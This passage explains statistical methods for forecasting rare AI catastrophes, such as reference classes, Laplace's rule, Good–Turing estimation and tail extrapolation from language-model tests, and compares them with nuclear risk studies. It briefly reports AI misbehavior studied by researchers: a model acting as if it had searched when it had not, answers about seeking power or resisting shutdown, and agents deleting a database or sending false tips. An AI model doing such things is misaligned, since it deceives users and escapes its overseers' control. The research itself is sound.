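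The biology of extinction helps in choosing a reference class. Steinhardt explains that predators rarely drive their prey extinct, because the prey evolve defenses and a predator that runs out of prey starves. Humans escaped both limits by moving quickly into new regions and eating many different foods. Freitas-Groff quotes figures that fit this explanation. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had long lived alongside humans or their ancestors. Climate change also contributed, so humans may not be responsible for all of these extinctions.

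The estimate from inventions depends on how many one counts as threatening. Since no invention has caused human extinction, Freitas-Groff uses a formula for events that have never happened, which gives a lower probability the more threatening inventions there have been. His results range from 0.6% to 6.3%, which correspond to about 81 and about 7 threatening inventions from the same historical list.

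He considers the last two classes the least informative. None of the curves he fitted to deaths from AI passed a statistical test of fit. The class of defective products includes the share of car models that manufacturers eventually recalled, 58.5%, and the chance that recalled meat kills someone, about one in five billion. An average of these two numbers has no clear meaning, and neither number is a probability of extinction.

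Freitas-Groff also estimates what share of humanity's resources AI would control after 50 years. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up 4% of animal biomass. Averaging such measures, with similar adjustments for apes, primates and speed, gives about 6%. This is a share of resources, whereas the 6.7% above is a probability. The average for governments and corporations is 20%, based on measures such as public spending as a share of US GDP.

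AI could also control resources without causing harm. It could manage a fifth of the economy on people's instructions and leave them better off, and Freitas-Groff notes that a takeover in his broad sense could in theory increase human potential. These shares suggest how much influence AI might have, but a forecaster still has to estimate how often such influence would end in catastrophe.

### How to combine the classes

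A forecaster who can't choose between two reference classes may want to average them, but the method of averaging can matter more than the data. For example, other proposed causes of extinction give a probability of 0.005%, and dominant species give 6.7%. The arithmetic mean is about 3.3%.

The alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. Freitas-Groff applies it to odds, p / (1 − p), and converts the result back to a probability. The odds in this example are 0.000054 and 0.0717. Their product is about 0.0000039, and its square root is about 0.002, which gives a probability of about 0.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 17 times higher.

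The weights matter as well, and they affect the two means differently.

| Weight on dominant species | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the lower one fell from 0.005% to zero, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to zero. To avoid this, Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the smallest other value before he calculates geometric means. For existing AI systems, his summary gives a geometric mean of 0.14% and an arithmetic mean of 0.07%. A geometric mean can never be higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, but he replaced the zeros only for the geometric mean. Replacing them in both calculations would give an arithmetic mean of 0.16%.

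The right mean to use depends on why the classes give different risks. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is like a newly dominant species, with a 6.7% risk, and a 50% chance that it is like the other proposed causes, with a 0.005% risk. By the rules of probability, the forecaster's overall estimate must be the arithmetic mean, 3.3%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough measurements of the same risk, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

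Reference classes for AI aren't a complete list of what AI could turn out to be, and they don't all measure the same thing. Across all his extinction classes, Freitas-Groff gets 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean. If a government would act on a 1% risk but not on a 0.1% risk, its decision would depend on which mean was used. A single combined number is therefore of little use without the method used to calculate it.

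### The argument for using none of them

Such wide differences have led some critics to reject these probabilities as a basis for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the case in detail. "Existential risk" here mainly means the risk of human extinction. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom has to give them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs.
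2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by past cases, by a theory of how the event comes about, or by personal judgement backed by a good track record.
3. No past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough.
4. No accepted theory allows anyone to calculate the risk.
5. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging such risks.
6. Therefore, governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

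Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they accept that companies and researchers may find such forecasts useful. They also support forecasts of AI milestones if the outcomes are clearly defined and have some practical importance.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A coin toss closely resembles earlier tosses. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. A Greek exit from the euro would have been more unusual, since no country had left by 2015. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even this belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much more unusual than a Greek exit.

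Uniqueness alone can't rule out a forecast, because every event is unique if we describe it in enough detail. The critics' stronger objection is that none of the proposed classes bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is mostly right about building it, since the extinction of the mammoths doesn't help us predict progress in computing. It is less clearly right about losing control. If a much more capable AI did appear and pursued its own goals, what happened to other species after humans arrived would be at least weak evidence about what could happen to humans. A reference class may therefore help with one part of the forecast even if it can't supply the whole probability.

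For the fourth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as an exception. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable relationship between small AI failures and extinction. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match human abilities from the amount of computation in the human brain, but their assumptions are much less well supported than those in the asteroid calculation, and the method leaves out the question of control.

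The fifth premise rests partly on a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict two different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities and state them, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster does worse only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and even there the Brier scores barely differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it would take about 100 million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

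This conclusion is too strong. The number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough to compare their Brier scores. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Extreme overestimates are even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% is probably too high, because if it were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none.

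But the result would be relevant only if those 300 or 800 events resembled an AI catastrophe, which brings back the reference class problem. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announces that aliens will land within a year, but that record would not persuade anyone.

### Replies about policy

Even if all five premises were true, it would not be obvious what a government should do. One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody knows the risk, as they maintain, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Their essay contains a partial answer, that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. But this is a political principle, and people who think developers are imposing a risk on everyone else could place the burden on the developers.

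*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a vague probability can justify precautions if enough of it lies in a dangerous range. The essay's example is a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. The principle is reasonable, but the 1% also needs a justification, which Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for.

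In another reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for such events are useful for policy. Hickman worked at Metaculus at the time and disclosed this. Numbers make forecasters accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress, though that is only indirect evidence of accuracy about extinction.

A related complaint is that people on each side of an argument keep offering the reference class that suits them, a habit known as "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In his collection, only the undivided figures for extinct megafauna give a chance of extinction above 50%, apart from some measures of product recalls, which aren't about extinction. Someone who wants a probability close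 to zero has to rely mainly on natural disasters and similar threats.

A wide range of estimates can also settle some decisions. Freitas-Groff reports that different ways of combining the classes give probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. A cheap precaution worth taking at 1 in 10,000 is worth taking anywhere in that range, while none of these estimates justifies a very costly measure that makes sense only above 1 in 3. For measures in between, a government would need better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The range depends on the list of classes, and a class that nobody thought of could widen it.

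### How to choose a class

Venn preferred the statistics on tuberculosis because lungs affect health more than birthplace does. A forecaster of AI catastrophe can likewise ask whether past cases share a causal mechanism with the one in question. Product recalls do not. Epidemics partly do, because a pathogen copies itself and spreads as an AI might, though it doesn't make plans. The arrival of humans is a better match for an AI that competes for resources. If the danger is a human using AI to start a war, the historical rate of major wars is a more sensible starting point.

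The forecaster should also write down the rules for including a case before counting, because it is otherwise too easy to adjust them until the rate looks right. Steinhardt counts 11 catastrophes since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within ten years, but 51 if the minimum is 0.1% and there is no time limit. Both counts are legitimate, but the one used has to match the event being forecast. Rules are even more important for vague categories such as "inventions that might have seemed threatening". One safeguard is to have people who don't know how the result will be used decide which inventions belong.

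Many popular analogies leave out the cases in which nothing bad happened. People often compare humanity's future under AI to the fate of gorillas, which now depends on humans. To turn this into a base rate, we need to count every arrival of a more intelligent species, including those that did no damage. Similarly, a class of dangerous inventions has to include inventions that people feared but that turned out to be safe. But harmless cases belong only if they meet the same criteria as the harmful ones. If we add hundreds of small monkey species to the class of dominant species, the risk looks tiny, but we learn little about AI.

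Several classes will usually pass these tests. The forecaster should then report the estimate from each class, the weight given to it, and the method used to combine the estimates. For extinction within 50 years, that means publishing the 0.005% and the 6.7% as well as any average. A reader who considers AI more like a new species than like an asteroid can then change the weights and see how much the final probability depends on that judgement.

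## What probability should be given to a harm that has never happened?

The reference classes for an AI catastrophe give such different rates that a forecaster may prefer to start from AI's own record, which contains no catastrophes. Dividing zero by the number of years gives a rate of zero, which is a poor forecast because every kind of disaster had a count of zero until the first one happened. Under the rules of probability, there is also no evidence that can raise a forecast that starts at exactly zero.

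A long period without a harm is still evidence that its rate is low, and simple formulas can estimate how low. Other methods use data on related events, such as kinds of incident that have occurred only once, or smaller accidents of the same type.

### No events in n trials

A trial is one opportunity for the event to happen, such as a year, a flight or a conversation. If the event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore uses 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate after n trials without an event. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. The same calculation gives the figure of 250 million miles for a driverless fleet without a death.

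The approximation works well above about 30 trials. For 10 years without the harm, it gives an upper bound of 30% a year, while the exact bound is 26%. Even a large test may not rule out a lot of harm. A developer who checks a million conversations and finds no dangerous reply can conclude that the rate is probably below 3 per million. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 dangerous replies a day.

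The rule of three gives an upper limit, but a forecaster needs a single number. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to get one in the eighteenth century. He assumed that before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each trial without the event makes high values less plausible, and after n such trials the average value of p is 1/(n + 2). This is the event's frequency in the record after adding two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without.

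The Jeffreys estimate, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds only half an event and half a non-event, so it gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n years without an event. After 10 such years, Laplace's rule gives 8.3% a year and the Jeffreys estimate gives 4.5%.

Neither starting assumption is the only correct one. The Jeffreys version puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, which suits events that are probably very rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often OpenAI's models will misbehave. They compare forecasts with outcomes as ratios, which a count of zero would make infinite or undefined. The Jeffreys estimate avoids this by turning zero cases in 100,000 conversations into a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

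### The start date

With long records the two formulas differ by a factor of about two. The choice of when to start counting can matter much more.

To forecast several years ahead, we multiply together each year's chance of staying quiet, given that all the earlier years were quiet. Under Laplace's rule, after 10 quiet years that chance is 11/12 for the next year, 12/13 for the year after, and so on up to 20/21 for the tenth. The product is 11/21, so the chance of at least one event in those 10 years is 10/21, or about 48%. In general, the chance of at least one event in the next m years after n quiet ones is m/(n + m + 1).

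One could start counting the years without an AI catastrophe in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, or in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Quiet years up to 2026 | 95% upper bound, per year | Laplace, per year | Jeffreys, per year | Laplace, next 10 years | Jeffreys, next 10 years |
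|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (since 2022) | 53% | 17% | 10% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 (since 2016) | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 48% | 29% |
| 70 (since 1956) | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12% | 6% |

All three rows describe the same world, yet the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade ranges from 6% to 67%. A forecaster can't work out from a count of zero when the danger began. The early decades are weak evidence of safety because no AI system of the 1960s could have caused a catastrophe. But starting the count in 2022 discards nearly all the data and leaves a forecast that mostly reflects Laplace's starting assumption.

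Shortening the trial barely changes the result. If each day is a trial instead of each year, the chance for the next decade rises from 48% to 50% after 10 quiet years, and from 12.3% to 12.5% after 70. For short trials the formula is close to m/(n + m), which stays the same when both periods are divided into smaller trials. Long trials do change the result, so a forecaster who treats the past decade as one quiet trial gets 1/3 for the next decade instead of 48%.

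The probability from Laplace's rule also depends on how the forecaster describes the event. Suppose a forecaster splits "AI catastrophe" into ten kinds, none of which has happened in 10 years. Each kind gets a probability of 8.3% for next year, so the chance of at least one is 58% if they are independent. If the forecaster treats AI catastrophe as a single event, the same 10 years give 8.3%. The rule also ignores severity, so an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills a tenth of humanity get the same probability if neither has happened.

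### Semi-informative priors

A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster starts with before looking at the record. Laplace's prior gives the event a 50% chance in the first trial. If each trial is a day, it implies a 99.7% chance of at least one event in the first year. Years without an event soon correct this, but for an AI catastrophe there may be few relevant years, so a more sensible starting point would help.

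Davidson developed such a method for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). The report forecasts when someone will build artificial general intelligence, but the mathematics applies to anything that has not happened yet, including harms. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are attempts that each either succeed or fail.

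The forecaster chooses a start date, a definition of a trial, the probability f of success in the first trial, and a number v of "virtual successes", which sets how much weight the prior gets against the record. After n failures, the probability for the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

When f is 1/2, setting v to 1 gives Laplace's rule and setting v to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys estimate. A larger v makes the forecast respond more slowly to failures. If v is 1 and each trial is one year, the chance of at least one event in the next 10 years is as follows.

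| First-trial probability | After 10 quiet years | After 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 48% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

With a low first-trial probability, the start date hardly matters, but the result then depends on that probability. The forecaster has to estimate it, for example from how often comparable projects succeeded in their early years, which again requires choosing a reference class. Davidson also tried defining trials by researchers' working years and by the computing power used to develop AI, so that years of heavy investment count for more. The central estimate was about an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The method deliberately leaves out most of what people know about the technology, so its estimate is a starting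 point, and the progress of AI since 2021 is a strong reason to move well above it.

One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the approach useless, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on every later trial. Nobody has to identify a first trial, because the first-trial probability is only an estimate of how likely success seemed early on, and one could equally state it for the first decade. The objection about later trials is harder to answer, because the model assumes the same unknown chance in every trial, whereas research builds on earlier research, and a dangerous system may become possible only after many harmless ones.

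A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the prior puts success too far away because more people ask when AI will arrive as the technology approaches. Someone who asks is therefore probably near the end of the wait. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, half of them ask within the last doubling. But this assumes that the wait ends in success. Interest in a technology can also grow for years and then collapse, and people asking at the peak would have reasoned the same way.

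### How likely is a new kind of incident?

Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next case of harm will be of a kind not yet on record, even if a forecaster cannot name that kind. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species remain undiscovered.

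The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. Here is an invented record of 40 AI incidents.

| Kind of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 15 |
| Invented legal citations | 10 |
| Self-driving collision | 6 |
| Leak of personal data | 4 |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | 2 |
| AI agent deletes a company's database | 1 |
| AI agent sends police a false tip | 1 |
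| AI recommends the wrong drug dose | 1 |

Three of the 40 incidents are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 3/40, or 7.5%. This is the chance that an incident picked at random from the 40 would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 39.

The estimate depends on how finely we sort the cases. If we put both agent incidents under "AI agent exceeds its instructions", only the drug error is still alone in its category, and the estimate falls to 2.5%. If we instead divide the frauds by whose voice the criminal copied, and five of the voices appear only once, the estimate rises to 20%. Anyone using the method should therefore fix the categories before counting.

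Good–Turing estimation also assumes that the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases, but news-based incident databases aren't random samples. Journalists prefer novel incidents, which increases the number of kinds seen only once, while an editor's search for one type of incident adds many cases of the same kind. And the method can't predict how bad a new kind of incident will be. In the invented record, the next new kind is more likely to be something like the deleted database than a catastrophe.

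### From frequent small events to rare large ones

Severity comes in if small events follow a regular pattern that we can extend to large ones. Earthquakes are the standard example. In 1944 the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published the law that now carries their names:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

*N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or above, *a* measures how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1. When *b* is 1, each additional unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more should have about one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one a century of magnitude 8 or more, even if nobody there has ever recorded one that large.

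A small error in b grows as the extrapolation extends to larger earthquakes. With the same 100 earthquakes a year at magnitude 4, a b of 0.8 would give a magnitude 8 every 16 years, and a b of 1.2 would give one every 630 years. The extrapolation is reasonable because small and large earthquakes both come from slipping faults, but it fails above the size that the local faults can produce.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied the same idea to terrorism in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated the probability of at least one attack in 1968–2007 as deadly as the one on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people in New York. The next deadliest of the 13,274 fatal attacks in their data killed about 500.

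The researchers removed the September 11 attack from the data and fitted a curve to the other attacks that killed at least 10 people. A power law fitted well, and attacks ten times as deadly were about 25 times rarer. The fitted curve gave each fatal attack a probability of 0.000027 of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of such events is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%. To allow for chance variation, they drew 10,000 new samples from their data and refitted the curve to each.

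Two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted the data about as well but fell faster at the far end, giving probabilities of 11% and 19%. When the researchers estimated where the tail begins from the data, instead of fixing it at 10 deaths, the power law gave 35%. Their published range of 11–35% covers only these central estimates. The 90% confidence intervals extend from 6% (log-normal) to 67% (power law with the estimated threshold). Separating attacks by weapon gave 56%. These results support the researchers' conclusion that an attack on that scale was not a freak event, but they vary too much for us to know whether the chance was one in ten or one in two.

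For 2012–2021, they forecast the chance of another such attack under three assumptions about how common terrorism would be.

| Fatal attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The number of attacks matters even more than the curve and is hard to predict. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A single decade can't test the middle forecast, a 19–46% chance, because either outcome is consistent with it.

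The forecast also assumes that attacks are independent and that the pattern of their severity stays the same. Paddock (2013), in an *Editorial* introducing the paper, reports that other statisticians questioned both the tail model and the independence of attacks. One response, *Discussion of “Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events”* (2014), expresses doubt about the value of long historical trends when past events are the only evidence for a rare future one. Clauset and Woodard got a similar result using only the attacks before September 11, which gives some support to the assumption about severity. However, their method cannot account for new weapons or defenses, and it reflects past security measures only through the attacks they failed to stop.

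For AI, a forecaster would first need a large set of incidents with comparable measurements of severity, which the incident databases don't yet provide. The small and large events would also need to have the same cause. Deaths in self-driving crashes might help predict a crash that kills dozens of people, but they have no obvious connection to an AI system taking control of infrastructure.

### Rare behavior in language models

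Extrapolation works better when researchers can run the system as often as they like. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of test prompts (messages sent to a model) to forecast the worst behavior among the many more prompts a model receives after release.

A test normally records whether the model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted behavior if someone sent it repeatedly. Even a test with no failures can then show how close the model came to misbehaving. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores. They plotted the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, fitted a straight line, and extended it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks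 the logarithm of the highest probability toward zero by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a 1% (10⁻²) chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10% (10⁻¹) chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answer.

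The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores.

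Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses the same answer in other words. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing key information, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, although a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in practice.

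The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but real services handle billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. In a real deployment, users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

Follow-up work confirmed that a test set can miss the prompts that matter most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, by factors of 5 to 246. These errors are larger than is typical, because they come from only 44 test prompts and from the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off. On most of the paper's other measures, such as reply length,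 the forecasts were too high.

Forecasts come out too low when a rare type of prompt is absent from the test but appears after release, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In an artificial game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Gentler training on the toxic prompts cut it by a factor of 3.2. The trained models were small, and a developer would have to check that training had not just moved the failures to cases the test doesn't cover.

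A straight line through a few extreme results can also mislead by chance. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how slowly the frequency of very toxic replies falls as toxicity rises. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change this measure by 0.28, a large effect. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The smaller sample had passed the usual test of whether the curve fits.

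*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. The method alters a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. If 200 of the altered model's 500 answers are harmful and each of the 200 has this weight, the estimate for the original model is 200 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.04%. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably have included no harmful ones.

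This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. It also showed that a single estimate is unstable, since harmless-looking changes of wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It moves toward severe behavior in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so four stages of 10% each give 0.01%. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often real users will see the behavior.

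The studies above test forecasts on simulated deployments. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no more accurate overall. The true rate had changed by at least half for 11 kinds, and the forecasts were more accurate for 8 of those.

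The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, and changes in what users asked mattered less. That is encouraging for forecasts from one model to the next, though it may not hold when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. Direct counting is also likely to miss very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

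Comparing such methods requires a score that penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities, which the Brier score barely does. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is ten times too high, but its expected Brier score is worse by less than 0.000001. Such errors matter because people miss real failures when a forecast is too low and waste effort on false alarms when it is too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a family of proper scoring rules that work across many orders of magnitude.

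### When exposure or the mechanism changes

Every formula based on quiet years assumes that exposure is about the same each year, but AI use has grown too fast for that. If the number of conversations doubles every year, next year will have about as many as all previous years combined. Laplace's rule, applied to conversations instead of years, then gives a 50% chance of at least one event next year, however long the quiet record. Applied to ten quiet years, it gives 8.3%. If use keeps doubling and nothing happens, the forecast for the following year will be 50% again, because the estimated harm rate per conversation halves each year while the number of conversations doubles.

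Forecasters can correct for growing exposure if they can measure it, by calculating the rate of harm per conversation, mile or unit of computing power. A new way for AI to cause harm is a more serious problem. A billion conversations with text-only chatbots, none of which led to a false tip to the police, would have put the upper bound for such tips at 3 per billion conversations, but that bound would not have applied once models could operate websites. A power law fitted to the old incidents, or a line extrapolated from the riskiest old prompts, would have been no better.

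A forecaster can allow for this by giving the new mechanism a separate probability. Suppose the harm has not occurred in 70 years of records, and there is a one-in-five chance that next year's systems will bring a danger to which those records don't apply. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1.4% for next year if nothing changes and 50% for the first year of a new danger, so the total is 0.8 × 1.4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 11%. If the forecaster puts the first-year probability at 1% instead of 50%, the total is 1.3%. In both cases, 1.1 percentage points come from the 70-year record, and the rest comes from the forecaster's judgement about a mechanism that nobody has yet observed.

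## How do other fields forecast rare disasters?

Engineers, seismologists, volcanologists and insurers all have to estimate the risk of disasters that they have seen rarely or never. They make up for the short record by counting more common events, such as failures of single parts, near misses, or earthquakes in other regions. Some of these methods have been used for decades, long enough to see how far off their forecasts tend to be and whether they are usually too high or too low.

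### Accidents in steps

By the early 1970s there had been too few reactor accidents to calculate how often they happen, but pumps, valves and generators failed often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined such rates to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study, traced many of its methods to the Department of Defense and NASA.

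The main tool is the event tree, a diagram that splits an accident into successive steps and gives each a conditional probability, which is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. Here is one path through a tree for a hypothetical nuclear plant.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.05 a year | Once in 20 years |
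| The first backup generator fails | 0.02 | Once in 1,000 years |
| The second backup generator fails | 0.02 | Once in 50,000 years |
| Operators don't restore cooling in time | 0.1 | Once in 500,000 years |

Nobody could observe a single plant for 500,000 years, but engineers can measure the first three numbers within a few years across many plants.

The table's figures hold only if the generators fail independently. In practice, a flood, a batch of bad fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then 0.002 from shared causes plus 0.018², or 0.0003, from separate ones. The total is 0.0023 instead of 0.0004, so the accident happens about once in 86,000 years. Adding a third generator would make the accident 50 times rarer if failures were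 independent. But if the shared causes disable the third generator too, the accident would still happen about once in 100,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

A tree also leaves out any accident its makers didn't think of. Suppose the tree omits that operators at the invented plant misread their instruments and wreck the core once in 20,000 years. The true frequency of core damage is then about once in 16,000 years, more than five times the tree's figure, even if every number in the tree is correct.

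### The record of reactor studies

The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this prediction with the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Those three core melts occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4%. This is fairly strong evidence that the prediction was too low for the world's reactors, though the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

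Omitted accident paths explain most of the gap. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked the instruments to show operators what was wrong, which the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk studies didn't yet cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known type of accident, which leaves one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction.

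People argued about the study's accuracy long before this record existed. In 1978 a review committee called its error bounds "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, used operating experience to argue that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. Engineers first got a camera into the damaged core at Three Mile Island in 1982.

Later estimates also differ from the accident record. A question-and-answer report by the NRC collects studies of 61 US reactors, which put the frequency of core damage (a less severe state than a melt) between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. Estimates from accidents worldwide range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. One estimate uses 11 accidents, some at early experimental reactors, while another uses three because it treats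 the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as a single accident.

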